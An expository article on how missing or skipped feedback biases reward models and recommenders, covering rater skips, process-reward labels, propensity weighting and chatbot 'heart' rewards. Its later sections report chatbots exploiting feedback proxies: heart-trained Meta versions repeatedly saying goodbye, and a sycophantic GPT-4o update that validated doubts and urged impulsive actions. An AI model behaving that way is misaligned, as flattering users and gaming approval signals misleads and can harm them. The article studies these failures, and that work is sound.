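Meta had a good reason to discard close pairs. The *Llama 2* helpfulness reward model agreed with the raters on 80.7% of pairs where they rated one answer significantly better. Agreement fell to 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for the lowest level, where guessing would give 50%. The safety model's agreement fell from 94.3% to 55.3% over the same range. *Llama 2* attributes the decline to subjective judgements and subtle differences between answers, and notes that human raters also agreed with each other less when the answers were similar.

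If raters forced to choose between equal answers pick at random, their choices push the scores apart in each direction about equally often. On average this has the same effect as a half-label, but with more noise. Breaking ties by habit, such as by picking the longer answer, is worse because the reward model learns the habit. Dropping close pairs removes both problems. A pipeline can also keep the pairs and allow for mistakes. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which limits the loss from any one mistaken label.

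Dropping close or difficult examples can skew a dataset because they are rarely a random sample. Meta had this problem with code examples that Llama 3 was trained to imitate. An earlier Llama model graded each example for correctness and style, and the team kept only those with perfect marks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate share of the challenging prompts. The team then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. Removing close calls from a preference dataset could unbalance its prompts in the same way, although Meta's examples were not preference pairs.

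Skips make the reward model's training data differ from the policy's. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* says that labelers skipped prompts whose task was very unclear. The final stage of training used about 31,000 customer prompts that no labeler had annotated, so nobody could skip the unclear ones. The reward model would have seen few examples comparable to those unclear prompts, though some were likely among the 7.9% of its training prompts that labelers marked as ambiguous.

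Little published work measures which items raters skip. Nakano and colleagues remark that flags were overused but give no rate. Disagreement is better documented. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether they would have skipped those comparisons or declared them ties.

### Steps after the first error

For mathematics, developers can train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. OpenAI released a large set of human step labels, PRM800K, with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) explains that annotators conventionally label steps only up to and including the first error. If the first error is in the third of ten steps, the labels are 1, 1, 0, followed by seven blanks.

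Labelling stops because the later labels would be ambiguous. In an example from *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of error detection, a solution computes x = 2 when x should be 3 and then applies valid algebra to the wrong number. An annotator could label the later steps correct because each follows from the last, or incorrect because they rest on a mistake.

Much training code leaves unlabelled steps out of the loss, so the model never trains on steps that come after a mistake and has fewer labels to train on late in a solution. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out that the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution if the error rate is constant. If each step has a 10% chance of being wrong, only about 14% of solutions still have a label at step 20. Whether a step has a label depends on earlier recorded labels, so the data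 are missing at random (MAR). But steps after an error have zero probability of being labelled (zero propensity), so reweighting cannot recover their labels.

How much this matters depends on how the pipeline uses the scores. If it uses them only to find the first step below 0.5, the untrained scores after that step have no effect. The *Uncertainty-Aware* paper instead multiplies all the step scores to grade a whole solution. Seven later steps scored at 0.9 each would cut the product roughly in half, while seven scored at 0.5 would cut it to less than a hundredth of its value. Both solutions would probably still rank below a correct one. The risk is greater if step scores serve as rewards, because the policy then learns from scores that no label has constrained.

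Another option is to fill the blanks with negatives. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) labels the first error and every later step as negative, which turns one negative in the ten-step example into eight. Whether those labels are right depends on what the score should mean. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels the solution so far by whether it contains an error. Under that definition, everything after a mistake is negative, so the fill is correct. If the score should describe each step alone, the fill mislabels the valid algebra in the ProcessBench example.

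Filling the unlabelled steps after a first error with negatives is more of a problem when the model corrects its mistake, because a policy rewarded with those labels would gain nothing from the correction. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) therefore labels later steps separately. A step that builds on the mistake is incorrect, and a step that repairs it or starts a sound new approach is correct. This takes more labelling work, but it suits models that often revise their own reasoning.

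Incomplete human labels can be more useful than plentiful automatic ones. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that a model trained on PRM800K located errors much better than models trained on a larger, automatically labelled set. But none of these models beat a majority vote when choosing among eight solutions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) likewise reports very poor error detection from a model trained on pseudo-labels (predictions used in place of human labels).

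### Ratings with some attributes missing

Some reward models predict several ratings for each answer, such as helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Often a rater has supplied only some of them. A masked loss skips the rest:

loss = Σ mₖ · (predicted ratingₖ − recorded ratingₖ)² / Σ mₖ

Here mₖ is 1 if attribute k has a rating and 0 otherwise. The divisor determines how much each rating counts. In the formula above, an answer with one rating counts as much as an answer with five, so its single rating has five times the weight of each of the other answer's ratings. Dividing by the total number of attributes instead gives every rating the same weight.

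Masking is a form of dropping, so it misleads if, for example, raters fill in an optional accuracy rating mainly when they spot a mistake. The WebGPT project's design could reveal this. For most of the project, raters had to complete the whole form in 10% of comparisons, while only the final rating was required in the other 90%. If the 10% were a random sample, a difference between the two sets of ratings would show that raters were selective about what they filled in.

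Nakano and colleagues trained their reward model only on the final rating. Having it also predict some of the other information did not significantly improve its accuracy. That result is weak evidence about masking in models that depend on several ratings. Such a model usually combines its predictions into one reward, so it needs a value for every attribute, including any that raters never scored for that kind of prompt. If raters scored safety only on risky requests, the safety score for a poem is an extrapolation, but the policy still trains on it.

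## What have recommender systems shown about ratings nobody gave?

A recommender system, such as the software that picks songs for an internet radio station, learns from a table of ratings with a row for each user and a column for each item. Nearly all of the table is blank. Researchers long assumed that the blanks were missing at random (MAR), so that a model could train on the ratings users had given and ignore the rest. They can't test that assumption with recorded ratings alone, so they have to collect some of the missing ones.

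### Ratings of songs that listeners had not chosen

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues ran this test on LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service. LaunchCast listeners could give the current song one to five stars, which influenced what they heard next. Over three weeks in 2006, 35,786 listeners answered a survey and then rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. For 5,400 of these listeners, the researchers also had at least ten earlier ratings of songs from the same set, given during normal use. They could therefore compare how the same people rated songs they had chosen to rate and songs picked at random.

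Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer among the random songs than among songs rated in normal use. The gap seems to reflect which songs got a rating, rather than listeners being harsher in the study. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both in the study and in normal use, and the two ratings mostly agreed.

Marlin and colleagues used the two sets of ratings to estimate how likely LaunchCast was to have a listener's rating of a song, depending on how much the listener liked it. The table shows these estimates beside the survey answers about how often people rate songs they hear.

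| Opinion of the song | Estimated chance that a rating exists | Listeners who said they rate such songs "very often" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 star (hate) | 1.4% | 77.6% |
| 2 stars (don't like) | 1.1% | 64.2% |
| 3 stars (neutral) | 2.7% | 36.5% |
| 4 stars (like) | 6.3% | 72.6% |
| 5 stars (love) | 22.5% | 93.9% |

On LaunchCast, a five-star song was an estimated 16 times as likely to have a rating as a one-star song, yet most listeners surveyed said they very often rate songs they hate. These results probably differ because the survey covered songs people hear, while the estimates cover all 1,000 songs, and LaunchCast used ratings to avoid playing songs a listener would hate. A missing rating could mean that the listener never heard the song or heard it and didn't bother to rate it. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, link the low figure for neutral songs to the interface.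 Rating was the only way to change the playlist, and listeners had no reason to change it when they felt indifferent about a song.

Sixty-five percent of listeners said that their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it, which is direct evidence that the ratings were missing not at random (MNAR). The gap between the two distributions does not prove this by itself, as Marlin and colleagues acknowledge, because the chance of a rating might have depended only on recorded facts, such as the listener's other ratings. The participants were volunteers and every song already had at least 500 ratings, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

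### What ignoring the blanks did to predictions

Marlin and colleagues then trained models on about 218,000 ratings that listeners had chosen to give and tested them on 50,000 ratings of random songs. Their baseline model, which grouped listeners with similar tastes and ignored the blanks, was off by 1.21 stars on average. Adding the five estimated chances from the table to the same model cut the error to 0.71 stars.

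The researchers had estimated those chances from about 4,000 random ratings by 400 other listeners. When the model had to learn the chances itself, it still beat the baseline but came nowhere near 0.71, even with a strong hint about the right values. It tended to treat almost every missing rating as two stars. That explanation fit the log well, and only random ratings could show that it was wrong.

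Developers usually test a recommender by holding back some of the recorded ratings and checking its predictions against them, but this can favour the worse model. *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (Marlin and Zemel, 2009) tested models on LaunchCast data, using both songs that listeners had chosen to rate and songs picked at random. The model that ignored missing ratings predicted better than the models that accounted for them on the chosen songs, but worse on the random ones. In the extreme case where people rate only items they would give five stars, a model that always predicts five stars makes no errors on the held-back ratings, however bad the unrated items are. This case is plausible, since about 90% of YouTube ratings were once five stars.

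### Two ways to treat an item nobody clicked

Many services have no star ratings, only clicks, plays or purchases, so their logs contain no dislikes. A user who hasn't clicked on an item may dislike it, may never have seen it, or may still click on it or buy it later.

Hu, Koren and Volinsky's method from 2008, weighted matrix factorization, treats each blank as a weak zero. It enters 1 in the table for a click and 0 for a blank, and gives every user and every item a short list of numbers. To predict a cell, it multiplies the user's list by the item's list, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Training adjusts the lists to minimize

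Σ w · (recorded value − prediction)²

where w is 1 for a blank and larger for a click. Though each blank counts for little, together they still dominate. If a user has clicked on 20 of 10,000 items and each click has a weight of 40, the clicks have a total weight of 800 and the blanks 9,980.

This method treats every blank as equally good evidence of dislike. But a blank is stronger evidence when the user has scrolled past the item ten times than when the service has never shown it to them. A later method, exposure matrix factorization, therefore estimates the chance that the user saw each item and gives more weight to blanks where that chance is high. Saito and colleagues object that this concentrates training on popular items, which leads to poor predictions for rare ones.

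Rendle and colleagues took a different approach in 2009 with Bayesian personalized ranking, which gives the blank no value of its own. Training repeatedly picks a user, an item i that the user clicked and an item j that they did not, and reduces

loss = −log σ(score of i − score of j)

This is the Bradley-Terry loss from reward modelling, with the clicked item as the winner. It assumes that a user prefers everything they clicked to everything they didn't, but it doesn't assume any order between two unclicked items. This is useful because the system chooses among unclicked items when it recommends something new.

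But pairwise training still treats an item the user never saw as worse than every item the user clicked. Suppose half of all users see song A and 30% of those like it, while 10% see song B and 60% of those like it. If people click on whatever they see and like, A gets clicks from 15% of users and B from 6%. When a user has clicked on only one of the two songs, that song is A about 73% of the time. Pairwise training and weighted zeros therefore both wrongly rank A first, although users who see B are twice as likely to like it.

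### Weighting each rating by its rarity

If a certain kind of rating has a 2% chance of reaching the log, each one that does arrive can stand for 50. This is the idea behind inverse-propensity weighting. Let L be the model's error on an item, which the pipeline can calculate only when a rating arrives (O = 1). If the data are MAR and the propensity e(x) is known and above zero, then

E[O·L / e(x) | x] = E[O | x] · E[L | x] / e(x)

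= e(x) · E[L | x] / e(x)

= E[L | x]

The weighted average over the ratings that arrived therefore equals, in expectation, the average over all ratings.

Imagine a listener who would give five stars to each of 100 jazz songs and two stars to each of the other 900 songs in a catalogue. Her true average is 2.3. She rates 20% of the jazz songs and 2% of the others, so the log contains 20 fives and 18 twos, which average 3.58. Each jazz rating gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and each other rating a weight of 1/0.02 = 50:

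(20 × 5 × 5 + 18 × 50 × 2) / 1,000 = 2.3

Under MAR, a model flexible enough to treat jazz separately doesn't need the weights. They matter when a developer wants one score for the whole catalogue, or when a model is too simple to fit both groups. If the chance of a rating also depends on the opinion, as it seems to have on LaunchCast, the same algebra works with P(O = 1 | x, R) as the divisor, but a developer can't work out that probability from the log alone.

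The disadvantage is variance. Suppose the listener rates only 0.1% of the songs outside jazz. Each of those ratings then has a weight of 1,000 and adds 2 stars to the estimated average. With the usual 20 jazz ratings, the estimate is 0.5 if she rates none of the other songs, 2.5 if she rates one, and 4.5 if two. She has a 6% chance of rating three or more, which gives an estimate of at least 6.5 on a five-star scale. The estimates average 2.3 over many repetitions, although none of them equals 2.3.

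Propensities this small do occur. According to *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism* (2018), the share of Yahoo! listeners who had not rated a song ranged from 64% to 99.6% across songs. If each song's propensity were set to the share of listeners who rated it, the weights would range from about 3 to more than 200.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of songs keeps the estimate within the rating scale but adds a small bias. With one rating from outside jazz, the listener's estimate becomes 2.27, but with none it is 5, because the log then contains only jazz. Clipping, another remedy, sets a minimum propensity. A minimum of 1% would cut the weight of 1,000 to 100, making the original estimate much steadier but lowering its average from 2.3 to 0.68.

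### How much did weighting help?

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) first tested the weights on film ratings whose gaps they had filled in with a model, so they knew every true rating. They made two sets of predictions, each correct except for a fixed number of mistakes. The first set predicted five stars for some films whose true rating was one, and its true average error was 0.102. The second predicted five stars for some films whose true rating was four, and its true average error was 0.026. Users in the simulation seldom rated bad films, so averaging the errors over only the visible ratings gave 0.011 for the first set and 0.173 for the second, which made the worse set look better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

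They then trained matrix factorization on real ratings, with and without weights, and tested it on random items. On the public version of the LaunchCast data, Yahoo! R3, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. The team also built a dataset, Coat, by having 290 online workers shop for a coat. Each worker rated 24 coats of their own choosing for training and 16 random ones for testing. On Coat, weighting cut the error from 1.20 to 1.09.

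The size of the gain may have depended on where the propensities came from. For Yahoo!, Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings to estimate how the chance of a rating varied with the number of stars. For Coat, they used no random ratings and predicted the chance of a rating from characteristics of the shopper and the coat. The error fell by 48% on Yahoo! and 9% on Coat. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

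### Adding a prediction as a second safeguard

A pipeline can also predict the errors it can't see. The doubly robust estimator, which *Doubly Robust Joint Learning for Recommendation on Data Missing Not at Random* (2019) applies to recommenders, combines these predictions with propensity weights. With L̂ as the predicted error and ê as the estimated propensity, each item contributes

L̂ + O · (L − L̂) / ê

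Every item starts with its prediction. When a rating arrives, the pipeline adds the difference between the actual and predicted error, scaled up to stand for similar items without ratings. Under MAR, the bias for items with the same x is

(1 − e/ê) · (L̂ − E[L | x])

The bias is zero if either the propensity or the prediction is right. If both are wrong, their errors multiply. For example, a propensity estimate 25% too high and a prediction 0.5 too high give a bias of only (1 − 1/1.25) × 0.5 = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

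A good prediction also reduces the variance. The formula works for ratings as well as errors. Suppose the listener who rates 0.1% of the songs outside jazz would give them 2 stars, and a model predicts 2.2. Each new rating then moves the estimated average by 0.2 stars instead of 2.

Estimated propensities that are far too small can undo these benefits. Li, Zheng and Wu (2022) prove in *StableDR* that the bias and variance of doubly robust methods can grow without limit as propensities approach zero. If the true propensity is 1% and the estimate is 0.1%, the first factor in the bias formula is −9, so the bias is nine times the prediction's error. Kweon (2024) argues in *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random* that existing estimators rely on models too crude to give accurate probabilities, and adds a step that calibrates both the propensities and the predicted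 errors.

### Learning from clicks without any dislikes

Neither estimator works directly on clicks, because the log doesn't show which unclicked items the user saw. Statisticians call this positive-unlabelled data. Their standard solution assumes that every liked item has the same chance c of getting a click, whatever the item and whoever the user. Let Y be 1 for a click and 0 for a blank, let ℓ₁ be the loss if the user likes the item, and let ℓ₀ be the loss if they don't. The risk estimate is the average, over all user-item pairs, of

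(Y/c) · ℓ₁ + (1 − Y/c) · ℓ₀

If a user likes an item with probability γ, the chance of a click is cγ, so Y/c averages to γ, which is the correct weight for ℓ₁. Writing α for the overall share of liked pairs, we can rearrange the estimate as

risk = α · (mean ℓ₁ over clicked pairs) + (mean ℓ₀ over all pairs) − α · (mean ℓ₀ over clicked pairs)

The middle term treats every pair as a dislike, and the last term removes the part of it that belongs to liked items.

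With 1,000 pairs, 100 clicks and c = 0.5, each click counts as two likes and minus one dislike. The totals are 200 likes and 900 − 100 = 800 dislikes, as the assumption implies. The negative weight can cause trouble in training because, with a logarithmic loss, a flexible model can lower the estimated risk without limit by becoming ever more certain that the clicked items are liked.

Using the same rate c for every item skews the estimate when some liked items are more likely to be clicked than others. Suppose the 200 liked items are half popular songs, which get a click 80% of the time, and half obscure ones, which get a click 20% of the time. The log still has 100 clicks and c still averages 0.5, but dividing by 0.5 gives 160 popular likes and 40 obscure ones instead of 100 of each. Saito and colleagues replace c with a separate propensity for each user and item. Dividing the 80 popular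 clicks by 0.8 and the 20 obscure clicks by 0.2 gives the correct counts. ImplicitRM applies this approach to reward models for chatbots.

In a simulation based on film ratings, where the propensities were known, the corrected loss beat treating missing feedback as zeros at every level of exposure bias. Its advantage was small when the bias was severe because the weights varied so much. Saito and colleagues then used Yahoo! R3, counting four and five stars as likes and hiding the other ratings from the model. On randomly chosen songs, their method with clipped propensities beat exposure matrix factorization by 20.4% on a measure that rewards putting liked songs near the top of a list of five, and by 9.6% on the share of liked songs that made the list. For the less popular half of the catalogue, exposure matrix factorization was better at choosing a single top song, and Saito and colleagues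 suspect this was because their propensity estimates were rough.

### Propensities come from the same biased log

To estimate an item's propensity on real data, Saito and colleagues divided its clicks by those of the most popular item and took the square root. This shows the main objection to all these corrections, which is that an item may have many clicks because the system showed it widely or because people like it, and we can't tell which from the log alone.

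Suppose 40% of users see each of two songs. Half of those who see the first song like it, but only 5% of those who see the second do, so their click rates across all users are 20% and 2%. Exposure was equal, so nothing needs correcting. The square-root rule still gives the first song a propensity of 1 and the second about 0.32. The corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.063, which shrinks a tenfold difference in appeal to about threefold. The rule also can't correct a wrong ranking, because dividing a click rate by its own square root always leaves the item with more clicks ahead. The gains on Yahoo! R3 therefore probably come from better predictions of how individual tastes differ.

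Estimates from a recommender's log can be biased even when the propensities fit the recorded data exactly. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) lists the usual conditions for propensity weighting. Every item needs some chance of being shown, clicks must reflect relevance once an item is shown, and no unmeasured factor may affect both exposure and relevance. Li (2026), in *PUID*, gives the example of salary, which can influence both what people click on and how they rate it. If the log omits salary, both inverse-propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator are biased.

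Schnabel and colleagues reply that propensity estimates don't have to be perfect, only better than assuming that every rating is equally likely to be observed. An item whose estimated propensity is twice the true one counts half as much as it should, but ignoring propensities could be worse. In their simulations, they estimated propensities from smaller and smaller random samples, and the weighted results never became worse than the unweighted ones. But those simulations had no hidden factors, and the propensity model had the right form.

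Several other methods try to do without random data. Zhu, He and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Implicit Recommendation and Propensity Estimation via Combinational Joint Learning*, learn propensities and preferences together, using different parts of the log so that errors in one don't feed directly into the other. They report an average improvement of 4% over the best alternative. Other methods assume that the true propensity lies within some range of the estimate and train against the worst case in that range. Li sets the range separately for each user and item, making it narrow where recorded features predict exposure well. Training against the worst case protects against hidden factors only if the range is wide enough, which researchers can't confirm from the log.

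*Unbiased Collaborative Filtering with Fair Sampling* (2025) attributes the bias that remains after weighting to inaccurate propensity estimates, and its method doesn't use them. Each time the method uses an item as the winner of a training pair, it also uses that item as the loser of another. A popular song then loses as often as it wins, so popularity alone no longer raises its score.

### Do the corrections survive a random test?

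Recent tests have had mixed results. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and random recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. They used KuaiRand, a log from a Chinese short-video platform that sometimes replaced one video in a user's list with a random one. Users watched an average of 34% of a video when the platform had chosen it and 13% when it was picked at random. But the 38 video categories ranked similarly in both logs, with a rank correlation of 0.78 and seven of the top ten categories in common.

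Zhang and colleagues tried a simple correction that removed each user's general tendency to watch more or less and took the overall level from the random data. The average error in the category means fell by 80%, mostly because the correction fixed the overall level. The error in the differences between categories fell by only 21%, and the ranking did not reliably improve. Since a recommender mainly needs the right order, the 80% figure overstates the practical benefit. They measured category averages, though, and did not train recommenders on the corrected data.

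Corrections for biased clicks in search engines can be tested against expert judgements instead of random recommendations. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, 2024) re-examined such corrections on data from Baidu, a Chinese search engine. The corrections consistently improved predictions of what people would click, but they did not consistently improve the ranking according to experts. The results also depended heavily on the choice of training loss and input features.

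How researchers build the test set also affects what a good result means. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) uses random test data where it exists. For other datasets, it samples the ordinary log so that every item appears equally often in the test set. That removes differences in popularity, but users still chose which items to click, so the test can miss the kind of selection that Marlin and colleagues found. *ConAlign* (2026) tests on random KuaiRand data but also trains on half of that random data, so a good score wouldn't show that the method works for a service with no random data.

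Data from random recommendations seems to stay useful for at least a short time. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between ordinary and random recommendations for each category over nine days, then used those gaps to correct data from the following eight days. The average error was 0.025, compared with 0.053 when they applied one correction to all categories. Collecting random data means showing people some things they probably won't like. KuaiRand limited this by replacing only one video in a list at a time.

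## What does a chatbot learn when a user's silence counts as a negative?

A chatbot with a "like" button produces data much like a recommender's click log, with a few confirmed positives and many blanks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot on such data. Users can long-press a reply to add a heart, and about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. Meta labelled replies with a heart 1 and all others 0, so about 99.9% became implicit negatives.

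### Why Meta wanted hearts

Paid raters follow written guidelines, and their priorities can differ from those of the product's users. Hearts come from the users themselves, and a service with millions of users collects plenty of them even at a rate of 0.1%.

Meta also checked whether hearts are correlated with users' later activity. Among new users, giving hearts to 10 percentage points more of the first day's replies was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. For someone with an even chance of staying, that means 52% instead of 50%. The same increase in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These figures compare different users, and people who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often, regardless of any single reply's effect.

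Another worry was that a heart applies to a single reply rather than a pair. Meta tested this on a public dataset of paired answers by keeping one answer from each pair at random and labelling it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. This supports training on single labels, but every 0 in the test was an answer a rater had rejected, so the test doesn't show what happens when most of the zeros are replies that nobody judged.

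### Upsampling keeps the order of the scores

A random sample of a million replies would contain only about 1,000 hearts. Meta instead built a training set of a million examples in which 100,000 had hearts. The reward model, P[Love], uses a reply and up to ten preceding conversation turns to estimate the probability that the reply gets a heart.

Upsampling hearts works like giving each of them a constant weight, so it can't correct a wrong ranking either. If the pipeline keeps a share s₁ of the replies with hearts and a share s₀ of the others, every reply's odds of a heart rise by a factor of s₁ / s₀. In logarithms,

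log-odds in the training set = true log-odds + log(s₁ / s₀)

Meta's upsampling changed the overall odds of a heart from 1:999 to 1:9. The ratio s₁ / s₀ is therefore 111, and every reply's log-odds rise by its natural logarithm, about 4.7.

More hearts per batch make the reward model easier to train, but Meta's update used only the highest-scoring of the four replies that the policy generated for a prompt. Adding 4.7 to the log-odds of all four doesn't change which one scores highest.

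If only satisfied users give hearts, the heart rate is a product of the same form as a click rate:

P(heart) = P(satisfied) × P(heart | satisfied)

The first factor can't vary much. If 70% of users are satisfied on average, satisfying everyone would by itself raise a reply's heart rate to at most 1.4 times the average. The second factor averages about 0.14% in that case, so it could easily be several times higher for some kinds of reply than for others. Large differences in heart rates therefore mostly reflect how ready satisfied users are to react. Part of that readiness may depend on quality, since a delighted user is probably more likely to react than a contented one.

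### What happened in the live test

Meta trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. All three were also trained on a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3. Meta then assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
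| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, these gains amount to roughly 100 and 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from below 1% to 19%. Meta treated all prompts as independent when calculating this interval, but one person often sends several, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

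Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the scores come from a reward model and have no natural zero. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a drop of 0.25 means raters would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time.

The heart-trained versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The rate at which they received hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. They ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the original did. The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, most often when the user's message was unclear and a question would have helped.

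The word "bye" accounts for little of the gain. In the training data, messages containing it were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. If that ratio held in the test, raising the share of these messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would lift the overall heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone.

To keep P[Love] from penalizing valid refusals, Meta filtered the training data with a small safety classifier. This barely helped, so Meta relied on the safety reward instead.

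### Why hearts cluster at farewells

Users often gave a heart to end a conversation warmly, when it can replace a typed "thanks". Earlier in a conversation, a user who likes a reply usually has something else to do, such as answering a question or making the next request. A good clarifying question gets an answer but no heart, so the pipeline records a 0. The final reply may then get a heart partly because of that question.

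*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a later Meta project, which trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs up to the final concrete answer rather than to earlier clarifying replies. Models trained to predict a thumbs up therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. Users also gave a thumbs up at the end of conversations, where flattery and good wishes are common.

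This project again entered a 0 whenever a signal did not occur. Silence therefore counted against a reply when the team predicted thumbs up, but in its favour when they predicted thumbs down, because a 0 then meant that nobody had complained. Another model predicted whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. That label is never missing, but people also stop when they have what they came for. It favours replies that keep a conversation going, whereas hearts favour replies that end one, because they are more common when a conversation is ending.

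Nie and colleagues concluded that these models were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. They kept two, the continuation and thumbs-up models, as extra scores for choosing which sampled replies to train on. Trained annotators' preferences remained the main reward. The team gives few figures for the biases it describes, so its account is better evidence that they occur than of how large they are.

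### What a correlation of 0.95 validates

Meta tested P[Love] on ten earlier versions of its chatbot. It compared each version's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in how often users gave heart reactions when they tried that version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. When Meta trained on P[Love], the average score rose by 18% and 33%, roughly in line with the change in heart reactions that followed.

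P[Love] is therefore a good predictor of hearts. But the predictions and the outcomes are both based on hearts, so anything that makes people react more without being more satisfied raises both. A reward model that had learned only which replies sound like a goodbye could also do well on this test if the versions differed mainly in how often they said goodbye. The paper calls hearts a practical proxy and does not claim to optimize true satisfaction. It also found P[Love] poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies.

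A second test has a similar weakness. P[Love] scored a reply with a heart above one without 85% of the time. The two replies usually came from different conversations, so the model could do well by recognizing the kinds of conversation in which people give hearts. Nie and colleagues found that their own signal models did this, identifying the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play or image generation, instead of judging the reply. Their models also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns. Neither cue helps a model choose between two replies to the same message.

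### What would happen if everyone rated every reply?

Some of what Meta saw would probably have happened even if every user had given feedback, because people like warmth and agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which preference models often favoured convincingly written sycophantic answers, which affirmed common misconceptions, over more accurate ones. Preference models learn from explicit choices between answers, so unrated replies can't have caused this.

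A reward model can also learn users' dislike of refusals when silence isn't counted as a negative. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT models. The team used a language model to judge from each user's next message how satisfied the user was, and dropped the cases that remained unclear. Some users had complained when the chatbot rightly refused a request, and the team corrected about 572 such labels in a dataset of 186,000. The reward model preferred a refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4% of test cases with the corrections and 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, the corrections reduced how often it preferred the helpful answer from 97% to 72%.

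The farewells and the missing questions fit better with silence being counted as a negative. A user who finds a clarifying question useful will usually just answer it, but might rate it highly if asked. Meta's test can't separate the two causes, because both heart-trained versions learned from the same labels. A service could separate them by asking a small random share of users to rate the reply they just received, much as researchers asked LaunchCast users to rate random songs. If farewells still scored highest, counting silence as a negative would not be the cause.

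### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a better-known problem with user feedback in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

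The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this reward, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI has not published a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs-based reward. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

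OpenAI does not say how it encoded replies that nobody rated. It may have dropped them, since thumbs-down ratings already supplied explicit negatives. The episode is therefore evidence about ratings users chose to give, and it can't show what happens when silence counts as a negative.

It does resemble Meta's case in how hard the problem was to detect. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before release and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The results were good, but the test was a poor check because it measured approval, which the model had been trained to win. Most of OpenAI's offline evaluations also looked good, though none of those it required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it.

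### Reading feedback in the user's next message

Users who never press a feedback button may still write "that's wrong" or ask for a shorter version. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled the user messages in 109 conversations by hand and found that, in longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, mostly negative. Peng and colleagues found much less feedback in an automatic analysis of 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, of which 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% expressed no view.

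Part of the difference probably comes from definitions, because Liu and colleagues count a rephrased request or a request for more information as negative feedback. Detection also matters. When they had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that people had marked. A pipeline that relies on such a detector will treat many users who complained as silent.

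These figures also show why silence is a poor negative label here. About 94% of the follow-ups that express a view are negative, but that doesn't mean 94% of users are dissatisfied. When Peng and colleagues checked a sample of the neutral messages, 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous reply, which a satisfied user might well send. They relabelled about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a reply on the same topic within two turns. Leaving out the other neutral cases avoids mislabelling them as negative, but the remaining labels come mostly from people with a complaint.

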